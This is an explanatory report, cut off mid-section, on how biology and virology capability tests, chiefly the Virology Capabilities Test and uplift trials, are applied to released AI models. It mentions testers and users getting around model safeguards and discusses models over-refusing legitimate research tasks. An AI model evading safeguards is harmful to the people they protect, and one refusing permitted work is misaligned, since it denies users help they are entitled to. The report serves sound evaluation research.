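# Newer biology and virology capability tests applied to already-released frontier AI models

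## What a biology capability test is and why released models are tested again

A biology capability test measures how well an AI model handles biological knowledge or laboratory problems that could serve harmful ends as well as good ones. Most of the models tested are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers run these tests before they release a model. Government institutes, universities and non-profit groups also run them, often on released models, which the public can already use.

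The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, first saw a model beat human experts at laboratory troubleshooting in mid-2024, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. By the time of the report, every frontier model the institute tested could do so. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Earlier studies and release assessments had mostly found that models added little risk. Reconciling the two findings requires understanding what each kind of test measures and how developers use the scores to decide whether to release a model.

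### From a test score to a release

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that many frontier developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to testing for dangerous biological capabilities. The reasoning behind these tests usually begins with a threat model, a description of who might do harm, by what route, and what help they would need. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting such tests proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), gives a made-up example. A small group with modest money and at most an undergraduate science degree tries to produce a dangerous pathogen, but lacks the specialised laboratory skills to do it.

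The developer then needs a capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. For this imaginary group, the threshold might be the ability to give expert advice on technique that a beginner can follow. Nobody can measure that directly before a release, so the developer picks a proxy test and decides which scores would count as evidence.

In McCaslin and colleagues' illustration, undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level ability, because picking an answer from a list is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the ability, so the developer must test further. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review of eight developers'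 practice for the research group Epoch AI, also found that poor results on real tests are a good sign that a model adds little risk, while good results are very hard to interpret.

After the tests, the developer judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, adds safeguards if it has or might have, and releases it if the remaining risk looks acceptable. Typical safeguards are training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running a second program that checks for harmful output. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows this pattern for biological and chemical capabilities, and so does Anthropic's policy. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections under that policy in 2025 because, as Ho and Berg recount, the company could no longer clearly rule out the danger. It had not shown that the model crossed the threshold, which would be a much stronger claim, and reports of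 such decisions often blur the two.

Developers run many biology tests after they finish training a model but before they add safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum. They want to know what the model could do if the safeguards failed. That worry is reasonable because the UK institute's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they had tried. Since these tests come before the safeguards, a published score may describe a version that no customer used.

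### Four kinds of evidence

A **knowledge benchmark** is a fixed set of questions with known answers. It is popular because testers can run it cheaply, repeat it, and compare models from different companies and years. By Ho and Berg's count, automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Such a test can show that a model has the knowledge the questions call for, but not that a person with the model would get further than a person without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives this gap as the reason for its experiment with people.

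In an **agentic test**, the model uses software tools over many steps to complete a task. For example, it might search a database, write and run code, then submit a finished design. This is closer to real scientific work, but failures are harder to interpret. SecureBio, a non-profit that builds many of the tests in this field, examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its staff saw strong biological reasoning, but simple mistakes, such as wrongly indented lines in a Python script, sometimes undermined it. Better tools could prevent such mistakes without improving the model's grasp of biology. Most of these tasks take place on a computer, so they don't test the physical work.

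**Uplift trials.** Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the internet or other ordinary resources alone. An uplift trial measures this difference by giving one group a model and a comparison group only the ordinary resources, then setting both the same task. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety research should centre on uplift because it is the marginal harm that a model makes possible.

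This is the most direct evidence of the four, though Ho and Berg list ways in which even a laboratory trial can mislead. If the organisers supply a working laboratory or choose too simple a task, they remove obstacles that a real attacker would face and overstate the danger. A short trial whose volunteers have little stake in the outcome may understate it. The essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* raises a third case, in which both groups succeed often. The model then adds little, but the result is still worrying, and safeguards on the model would do little to reduce the danger.

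In **expert red-teaming**, specialists question a model freely, follow up on its answers and look for weak points that fixed tests miss. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of bench experience spent about 22 hours in conversation with GPT-5.5. Sessions like these can reveal something unexpected or show that a model reasons well about unpublished work, but they don't produce a score that another team could reproduce. The results also depend on who is asking. GPT-5.5 refused so often in two of the experts' own fields of virology that they could not tell how much it knew.

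### What a score depends on

A hypothetical example, with made-up figures, will help explain the next few terms. A teaching laboratory writes a test of 100 questions about growing baker's yeast.

A model answers 55 of the 100 questions correctly, and ten yeast specialists average 40 on the same test. The specialists' average is the expert baseline, the human score used to judge a model's score. Against that baseline, 55 looks impressive, though it would be a mediocre mark on a school exam.

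Human baselines vary a lot in quality. The UK institute's 38% baseline for open-ended biology questions came from people with doctorates "or equivalent professionals", who could include someone with four years in biosecurity policy. Beating that group may mean less than beating working virologists. SecureBio often gives its experts only a subset of the questions. On one of its tests, the only specialist GPT-5.5 failed to beat had answered only two questions.

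Elicitation is the prompting, tools and settings that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. If the yeast model scores 55 when it must answer at once, and 68 when it can reason at length and search the literature, 68 is the better guide to what a determined user could get. The clearest measurements of this effect come from other fields. In software engineering, the UK institute found that in late 2024 the best externally built scaffolding (the tools and control code around a model) raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with only basic scaffolding. On cyber security tasks, two weeks of focused work on one model's scaffolding added nearly 10 percentage points. These figures can't be assumed to hold for biology, but the institute says it may be underestimating the best performance of the models it tests, partly because it does not always build custom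 scaffolding.

Refusals distort scores in another way. Suppose a model declines 40 of the 100 yeast questions and gets 45 of the other 60 right. Its raw score is 45%. Its refusal-corrected score, which counts only the questions it answered, is 45 ÷ 60, or 75%. The raw score understates the model's knowledge if it refused out of caution, but the corrected score may overstate it, since the refused questions could be the hardest ones. If the model had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 45% to 85%.

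*Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates from 7% to 74% across 16 combinations of model and software on 61 routine, legitimate research tasks. On SecureBio's test about human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 had a higher refusal-corrected score than GPT-5.5, but that score deserves little weight because the model answered fewer than a tenth of the questions and refused the rest.

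A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. If five successive models score 96, 98, 97, 98 and 97 on the yeast test, it has stopped measuring progress, and the missing marks may reflect faulty questions as much as missing knowledge. Ho and Berg judged in June 2025 that two of the three public benchmarks most common in developers' reports were largely saturated. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together. It found that many questions no longer helped distinguish the models, but a harder group still did, and recent gains were mostly in that group.

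### Why virology troubleshooting became the focus

Early sceptics believed that a chatbot could tell a would-be attacker nothing that a search engine would not. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes this view and a reply from Jasper Götting of SecureBio, who sees a stark difference between receiving the information already compiled and searching for the pieces, probably without success. The sceptics still had a point about tests of textbook facts, because written instructions for much laboratory work are easy to find and a model that recites them changes little.

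The working assumption was that people learn to tell why an experiment failed over years at the bench, from colleagues and from their own mistakes. Such practical know-how, seldom written down, is called tacit knowledge. In the invented yeast laboratory, the manual gives the temperature for the flask, but the senior technician knows from the smell that something else is growing in it. A troubleshooting question is meant to test this knowledge by describing a procedure that went wrong and asking for the cause and the remedy. Virology drew particular attention because some viruses spread from person to person and could cause an epidemic, the outcome biosecurity specialists fear most.

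Older benchmarks measured this knowledge poorly. Ho and Berg criticize one in which models had to spot artificial errors planted in published protocols, because real mistakes may look quite different and anyone following the protocol could consult the correct version. They thought another benchmark read like a science quiz. They found the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio built around practical troubleshooting, much more informative than either. The UK AI Security Institute took a similar view of its own question sets, saying that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that a researcher with a doctorate can give.

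Some tacit knowledge is manual skill, however, and a written question cannot test whether a person can carry out a delicate procedure or get access to a laboratory without anyone noticing. Ho and Berg take both objections seriously but do not think they settle the matter. The virologists whose discussions they reviewed did not single out manual skill as a much bigger obstacle than the others, and quite a few people already have laboratory access. This seems right to me as far as it goes, although only trials in which people do the laboratory work can show how much manual skill matters.

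### How a conclusion about an unchanged model goes out of date

A release assessment covers a model and a set of tests, so it can stop being a good guide to the risk even if the model doesn't change.

The most obvious cause is a harder or better-targeted test. A developer may have released a model because it did no better than a search engine on textbook questions. If someone later writes questions about failed experiments and the same model beats specialists on them, the earlier result is still correct, but it doesn't measure the capability that matters.

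Better elicitation can do the same without a new test. An assessor who reports a low score assumes that the model could do little better, but later users with better prompts or tools may get better results. McCaslin and colleagues complain that readers of developers' reports often cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak attempt to draw out its abilities.

Some test results lacked only a human baseline. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers do not consistently publish one, and that some claim a score "above human average" without saying which humans. By 2025 the best models exceeded the UK institute's 38% baseline for biology questions by up to 60% in relative terms, which is a score of roughly 61%. Few readers would find 61% alarming without knowing that experts scored 38%.

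Much of this testing happens after release because outside testers often cannot get access to a model before the public does. A developer rarely runs its private tests on a competitor's products, so comparisons across companies come later. Commercial deadlines also limit what assessors can test before release. Developers sometimes update a model after release, so anyone repeating a test needs to check that the model is unchanged.

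New evidence can lower concern as well as raise it. For example, a trial may find that a model with excellent scores gives people little help. If concern rises, the developer's options depend on how it released the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards the same week. If the company has instead published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot recall the copies, and the UK institute warns that users can cheaply remove any refusals the developer trained into the model.

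## Earlier studies and release assessments that found little uplift

Much of the support for the view that language models add little biological risk came from two experiments from January 2024. In one, RAND, an American policy research organisation, had teams plan an imaginary attack. In the other, OpenAI had biologists and students answer research questions. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic published reassuring assessments of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each case, many readers drew stronger conclusions than the researchers had claimed.

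### RAND's attack-planning teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested whether a language model helps people plan a large-scale biological attack. In four scenarios, teams of three researchers played different attackers, such as a doomsday cult and a private military company. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a detailed plan.

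In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet plus one of two language models from summer 2023. Eight of the twelve teams therefore had a model. RAND did not name the models, calling them LLM A and LLM B.

Four biology experts then scored the plans' biological feasibility and four security experts scored their operational feasibility, both on a scale from 1 (completely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Each expert scored the plans alone, then again after two days of in-person discussion. RAND combined the two kinds of score into one viability score by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which penalises lopsided plans. For example, a plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, lower than the 3.0 for a plan with two scores of 3.

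| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The teams with a model averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points worse than the teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 64% of the time. This is far from statistically significant, which usually requires a p-value below 0.05.

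The chat logs help explain the result. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to ordinary searching, and one team said it had "defaulted to using Google instead". LLM B refused less often, but it gave its answers in small pieces that users had to spend time checking. RAND therefore measured how much models helped people with safeguards on. It did not test models without safeguards or models trained further for the purpose.

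RAND also added three unusual teams to the third scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Both had access to a model, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the three lowest of all fifteen. These scores don't show whether models help beginners, because RAND had no team of beginners with only the internet for comparison.

The remaining team's members were skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, and their plan scored 5.24, the highest of all. Judging by the logs, however, they got their biology from careful reading of the academic literature, not from the model. The score is also probably too high, because only four experts judged the plan and they skipped the group discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, this team had the same model and scenario as the team that scored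 1.25. A team's make-up seems to have mattered much more than whether it had a model, as Mouton and colleagues also say.

The researchers concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the abilities of the models available in summer 2023. A p-value of 0.64 can't support that claim by itself, but they also relied on the logs, where they found no critical information that gave a team a meaningful advantage over the internet. Some model outputs were troubling, but similar material was already online.

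No team, with or without a model, wrote a plan that was scored as satisfactory. This could mean that such attacks are hard to plan, but RAND acknowledged that its volunteers may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers or been held back by the design of the exercise. Either problem could have hidden a real benefit from the models. The exercise also covered only planning, not laboratory work.

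RAND's researchers had not measured how far the task lay beyond the models' abilities, and they called it an open question whether the next generation could help. They wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND researchers returned to the subject in a 2025 paper.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

The trial in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had many more participants, but each did much less work. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly gave half of each group access to both GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half access to only the internet, so each comparison had about 25 people per side.

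Participants worked alone, under supervision, for up to five hours. They completed five research tasks from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Each task covered a different stage of creating a biological threat, and each concerned a different agent so that nobody could combine the answers into a complete method. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which participants had access to GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long the tasks took and how hard participants found each one.

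With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI found no clear gain in innovation and no time savings. None of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

OpenAI also counted how many people scored 8 or more for accuracy, because an average can hide a few people who come close to a complete answer. On almost every task, more people reached that level with GPT-4 than without it. These differences were not statistically significant either, although OpenAI called the overall effect for experts moderately large.

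The trial cannot show that experts gain more from a model than students do, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a special research version that answered risky questions directly, while the students had the standard version. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts', and some students spent a substantial part of their time trying to get around the safeguards. The students were also unusual, with more education and experience than OpenAI had expected and a median age of 25.

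The trial could have understated what GPT-4 offered, because the model had no web browsing or data analysis tools and some participants with access to it never used it. The gain in completeness may also partly reflect longer answers, which naturally include more details. The tasks measured access to information, and nobody had to make anything in a laboratory. OpenAI's researchers found more dangerous material online than they had expected, yet bioterrorism remained rare, so they came to think that laboratory access and expertise were likelier bottlenecks than information.

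OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small in this trial to be conclusive. The company added that future systems might provide sizable benefits to malicious people and asked for research on how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous.

### Why "not significant" is weaker than "no effect"

A study can fail to find a significant difference because no difference exists, or because it had too few participants to detect one, which can easily happen in a small study.

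Suppose 20% of beginners can work out why a loaf of bread failed to rise when they search the internet, and 40% can when they also have a chatbot. Researchers who don't know these rates test 25 people in each group, and the results match the rates exactly, with 5 successes in the internet-only group and 10 in the chatbot group. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the researchers report no significant difference, even though the chatbot doubles the success rate.

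Their 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fits the data, runs from 5 percentage points worse with the chatbot to 45 points better. The data are therefore consistent with both a chatbot that doesn't help and one that more than triples the success rate. The trial's statistical power, or its chance of giving a significant result, was only about one in three. Raising it to 80%, a common target, would require about 80 people in each group.

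The same calculation on RAND's published scores gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1.25 to +0.80 points for the effect of having a model. At the upper end, a model would raise the average plan's score from 3.5 to 4.3, which is not a negligible gain on a nine-point scale. Mouton and colleagues estimated that their sample could detect a change of about 1.0 point. But if scores vary as much as they did in this exercise, a true gain of one point would produce a significant result only about half the time, and a true gain of half a point only about one time in six.

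RAND also estimated that it would need a sample ten times larger to detect a difference as small as 0.22. That estimate looks too low, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference. Going from 1.0 to 0.22 multiplies it by (1.0 ÷ 0.22)², or about 21. That would mean roughly 250 teams of three, each working for seven weeks, and it is hard to imagine anyone running a study that large.

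OpenAI's study had more people but also made many more comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants give 50 comparisons. Even if GPT-4 made no difference, two or three would be expected to have p-values below 0.05 by chance. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which makes such false alarms less likely by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. Dividing by all 50 would lower it from 0.05 to 0.001. With 25 people on each side, the gap between the averages would then have to be about 0.9 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary) to count as significant, instead of about 0.5.

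In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without correcting for multiple comparisons. Statistical significance therefore depended on how OpenAI counted its comparisons, so the estimated gain and its uncertainty deserve more weight. The footnote doesn't prove that GPT-4 helped, because a test chosen after the results are in is less trustworthy. OpenAI also warned that statistical methods designed to avoid false alarms may suit this field badly, because missing a dangerous ability could be far worse than raising a false alarm.

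Many of these qualifications got lost when other people described the results. A newsletter item, *Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search*, said that the model posed "negligible additional risk". The Effective Altruism Forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* gave no caveat in its title, though its text warned that the result was sensitive to who was in each team. Even OpenAI described RAND as having concluded that language models "do not increase information access at this time", although RAND had compared the viability of written plans, not access to information. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, more accurately wrote that the findings of the two studies "should not be considered conclusive".

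The two experiments provide reasonably good evidence against a very large effect from the models of 2023, but weak evidence against a moderate one. If those models had turned ordinary teams into competent attack planners, RAND would probably have noticed, even with only twelve teams. OpenAI would probably have noticed if GPT-4 had made most of the students in its study perform like specialists on every task. Models have also improved since then. Ho and Berg found that on most public multiple-choice tests related to biological risk, models scored below human experts in early 2023 and then quickly overtook them. In 2026, other researchers ran randomised trials in which novices used newer models.

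### What developers concluded when they released the 2024 models

Developers publish their release assessments in documents called system cards or model cards. The cards for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are relevant here because researchers later gave harder biology tests to the same or closely related models.

| Model and date of the card | Rating | Biology tests before release | Specialists as a comparison |
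|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | AI Safety Level 2 | Automated knowledge tests, and tasks measuring help to non-experts | No specialist score in the card |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Low risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together | Experts and novices answering questions with and without the model, and automated troubleshooting questions | Experts took part as users, but the card has no expert score beside the model's 69% |
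| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | AI Safety Level 2 for its new ability to operate a computer | Biological tests under Anthropic's policy, and joint testing by American and British government institutes | Specialists from the two institutes took part as testers |

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test much like the GPT-4 trial. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a research version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. Gryphon Scientific again helped write the questions, which covered all the main stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI showed the pass rates in a chart but did not discuss them in the text. Its internal safety advisers rated the model borderline medium risk for persuasion and low risk in every other category.

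The card also reports that GPT-4o scored 69% on a set of biology questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI had the model answer each question ten times and graded its most common answer. The card gives no expert baseline for these questions.

A year later, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) included human baselines for a multiple-choice set on the same subject, also made with Gryphon Scientific. The expert consensus scored 80%, while an individual at the 80th percentile of those with doctorates scored 63%.

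If the two cards refer to the same questions and scoring, GPT-4o had already outscored most of the individual specialists when OpenAI rated it low risk. The match is plausible but unconfirmed, since OpenAI may have changed the questions or the scoring between the cards. Such a score wouldn't by itself make the rating wrong, and the advisers also had results from people who used the model. Still, the later baselines make the 69% look far more notable than it did in the original card.

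Anthropic rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet at AI Safety Level 2, which under its policy meant that the company did not think the model posed a risk of catastrophic harm. Level 3 would have required stronger protections. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that Anthropic ran automated tests of the model's knowledge and measured how much the model improved non-experts' performance. The model did not exceed the scores Anthropic had set in advance as signs that it was getting close to Level 3, although it was more capable in risk-related areas than the earlier Claude 3 Opus.

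Anthropic's assessment of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was lighter than the one its policy required for larger advances. The policy required the full set of tests only after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which measures the resources used to train a model and accounts for better training methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell short of that increase, but Anthropic, which had already run the full set on Claude 3 Opus, chose to test the new model anyway.

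Anthropic used internal techniques to get answers that the model would normally refuse to give, but acknowledged that the results might still be too low. Harmlessness training can make a model hedge its answers without refusing outright, and a vague answer may earn few marks even if the model has the knowledge.

Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* lists biology among the risks for which the company tested the upgraded October 2024 version under its policy. The American and British government AI safety institutes (the British one later became the UK AI Security Institute) each ran their own biological tests of the model as part of a joint evaluation (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They had access to the model for a limited period and gave Anthropic their findings before the public release. The two institutes also tested the biological capabilities of a version of OpenAI's o1 before its release,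 according to a second report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

None of these release assessments showed how the models compared with working virologists on practical laboratory problems. A model could fall below a company's threshold and still outperform many specialists on questions about failed experiments.

Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat human experts at planning cloning work, a routine way of copying and combining DNA, but did worse at reading scientific figures. Anthropic also reported that Claude went from below the level of world-class experts to comfortably above it within a year on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test.

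## The Virology Capabilities Test

That last comparison used the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio published in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its results are the main evidence that AI models already in public use had overtaken specialists at laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the first set of results, answered 43.8% correctly, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties.

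Both scores would be low for a university exam. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how SecureBio wrote the questions, how it marks the answers, and which experts took the test.

### How SecureBio wrote the questions

SecureBio wanted to measure the kind of advice that virologists get from colleagues when an experiment fails. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes recruiting virologists by email and at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting. Recruits needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience and averaged just under six. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter calls them "PhD-level virologists", which fits the average recruit better than the minimum requirement.

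68 virologists submitted more than 500 questions about problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, with writers and reviewers anonymous to each other. SecureBio tried the questions on non-experts and removed any they could answer with a web search. After these steps, 322 questions remained.

A model that answers these questions gives help that a beginner probably wouldn't find by searching the web. The answers may still be online, since the web-search check shows only that the non-experts didn't find them.

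Of the 322 questions, 221 include an image, such as a microscope photograph, and the other 101 are text only. The questions cover standard virology methods that researchers use every day for beneficial work but that could also be used to cause harm. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

The industry helped pay for the test through the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. SecureBio shares the questions with developers' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, but keeps them off the open web. This makes it less likely that a model was trained on the answers, which would raise its score without making it better at troubleshooting.

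### One wrong tick loses the mark

Each question describes an experiment and lists several statements about what went wrong or what to do next. The candidate has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

In an invented example, the lower leaves of a gardener's tomato plant have turned yellow, and the question lists five possible explanations, of which the second and fourth are right. A candidate who ticks only those two gets the mark. A candidate who ticks only the second, or ticks the second, fourth and fifth, gets nothing.

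Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which an AI company describes tests of its own model and a dozen others, gives the rule as a formula:

Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the candidate selected. The bracket equals 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of questions with a perfect answer.

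Guessing rarely succeeds under this rule. A question with five statements can be answered in 31 ways if at least one must be ticked, so a blind guess is right about 3% of the time. Questions in the current version of the test have four to ten statements, so the chance of guessing correctly ranges from about 7% down to about 0.1%. The experts' score of 22.1% is therefore much better than chance, though it looks low.

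SecureBio can also present the same questions as ordinary multiple choice or ask for a written answer. Ho and Berg point out that models do worse when they must select all the correct statements than in either of these formats. SecureBio recommends the select-all format and used it to test the experts.

### How SecureBio compares a model with an expert

A virologist who has spent years on one family of methods may know little about another, so SecureBio asked the virologists to name their areas of expertise and gave each of them only questions from those areas. They also saw no question that they had helped to write or review, according to *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an AI Frontiers article by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott. Matching the questions to their expertise favored the virologists, because the models had to answer questions from every area.

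To compare a model with one expert, SecureBio looks only at the questions that the expert answered. The following table shows the method with four experts, and all its numbers are invented.

| Expert | Questions in own specialty | Expert's correct answers | Model's correct answers on the same questions | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 (25%) | 9 (45%) | Model |
| B | 15 | 6 (40%) | 5 (33%) | Expert |
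| C | 25 | 5 (20%) | 10 (40%) | Model |
| D | 10 | 1 (10%) | 5 (50%) | Model |

The model outscores three of the four experts, or 75%. It scores lower than expert B, whose specialty is a weak area for the model, although its overall score is much higher than the experts' average of about 24%.

When compared on the same questions, o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists. The share of experts that a model beats is the fairest figure for comparing it with people. Comparing the overall scores, 43.8% for o3 and 22.1% for the experts, is less exact because o3 answered all 322 questions and each expert answered only some of them.

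Any single comparison is still unreliable. An expert who knows the answers to a quarter of the questions in her field could easily get three or seven right out of 20 instead of five. These chance differences matter less across a whole panel, but they can determine the result for a model that scores close to a typical expert.

### How long released models had been ahead

In the first set of results, all but one of the frontier models scored above the expert average, according to the Center for AI Safety. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and beat 81% of the experts on their own questions. OpenAI's o1 beat 89% of the experts.

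The test makers concluded that the best model of April 2025 was far better than most specialists at these questions, and that models had overtaken specialists long before anyone measured it. OpenAI released that best model, o3, on 16 April 2025, less than a week before the results came out, so its score supports only the first conclusion. SecureBio's statement that models had "begun to surpass experts a year ago" depends on the scores of the older models in the table.

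| Model | Release | Score on the whole test | Share of experts it beat | Time from release to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | – | 67% | About 14 months |
| GPT-4o | By August 2024 | – | 53% | At least 8 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% | About 6 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% | Less than a week |

SecureBio names Gemini 1.5 Pro as the first model to beat the median expert, which gives the longest lag, 14 months from February 2024 to April 2025. But Google updated Gemini 1.5 Pro during 2024, and SecureBio's post gives a version date only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If SecureBio tested a later version of Gemini, the lag would be shorter.

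GPT-4o came close to tying with the median virologist. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio's Bryce Cai cautiously described it as matching the median virologist rather than beating them. The published percentages would all fit a panel of 36 experts, for example, with GPT-4o beating 19 and failing to beat 17. On a panel of that size, GPT-4o would have fallen behind the typical expert if it had failed to beat two more of them.

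The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is therefore the most reliable. For about six months, the public had been using a model that outperformed three-quarters of the virologists in their own specialties, and nobody outside Anthropic or the test makers could have learned this from published results. The VCT compared the models with working virologists, which the release assessments of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had not done, but it did not show that either company had misjudged the risk.

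The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, does not explain the models' success. Developers began to release reasoning models in autumn 2024, and SecureBio points out that Gemini 1.5 Pro had already passed the median expert by then.

SecureBio attributes the models' performance to the amount of text they learned from. The answer to each question represents the agreed view of a few virologists, and individual virologists were worse at identifying that view than SecureBio had expected. A model has learned from papers, patents and online forums across the whole field. SecureBio's post, written by a virologist, compares this to how doctoral students solve problems by showing their results to several colleagues with different experience.

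### Scores since 2025

SecureBio keeps a public dashboard of its results and runs every model with the same settings, so scores from different years are reasonably comparable. The best models have continued to improve.

| Model | Date of SecureBio's test or report | Score on the whole test | Compared with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | Beat 94% of them |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | Beat all of them |
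| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% | Beat all of them |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 61% | Far above the median |

GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, the highest of any model when SecureBio tested it, and was the second model to beat every expert on the panel, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the next record, about 54%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts that model at about 61%, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio now plots the expert baseline at 21.6%, half a point lower than in 2025, so the best models score nearly three times as high.

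Small gaps between neighbouring models mean little. Three percentage points on this test amount to about ten questions, and the four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested ranged from about 59% to 62%. The gain from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra over 19 months was much larger, at about 55 more questions answered perfectly.

A model can beat the experts without the test being saturated. Anthropic called the test saturated in its system card for the Claude 4 models because those models had exceeded the expert baseline, but Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake. The best score at the time was o3's 43.8%, and they considered it implausible that half of such carefully reviewed questions could be faulty. Models have since gained another 17 points, which has proved them right. Still, nobody knows how high a perfect model would score. SecureBio had noticed a few questions on which models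 consistently disagreed with the official answer, and some of those answers may be wrong.

The 2026 scores for OpenAI models come from versions that SecureBio tested before release with OpenAI's filters for biological content switched off, so the released models may give customers less help. GPT-5.5 refused none of the questions, and the score for GPT-6.2 Astra excludes any questions it refused.

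Tests of models with published weights come closer to showing what capabilities anyone can obtain. Reflection tested its own model, Beam, and twelve other open-weight models on the 107 text-only questions in the revised VCT. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, Inkling 1T scored 55.5%, Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52%, and two Kimi models scored about 50%. Experts scored 21.1% on the same questions. Reflection counted refusals as wrong answers, so the scores may slightly understate the models' abilities. The scores are not directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 61%, because Reflection left out questions with images.

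The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a model Meta built for programming scored roughly the same as the human experts on the 101 text-only questions from the original test. It did no better than other models with published weights.

It is surprising that a programming model scored about as well as virologists answering questions in the fields they knew best. Perhaps it had learned a lot of virology from general text, as most large models do, or perhaps the virologists' 22% score understates their ability.

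### Whether the experts could have done better

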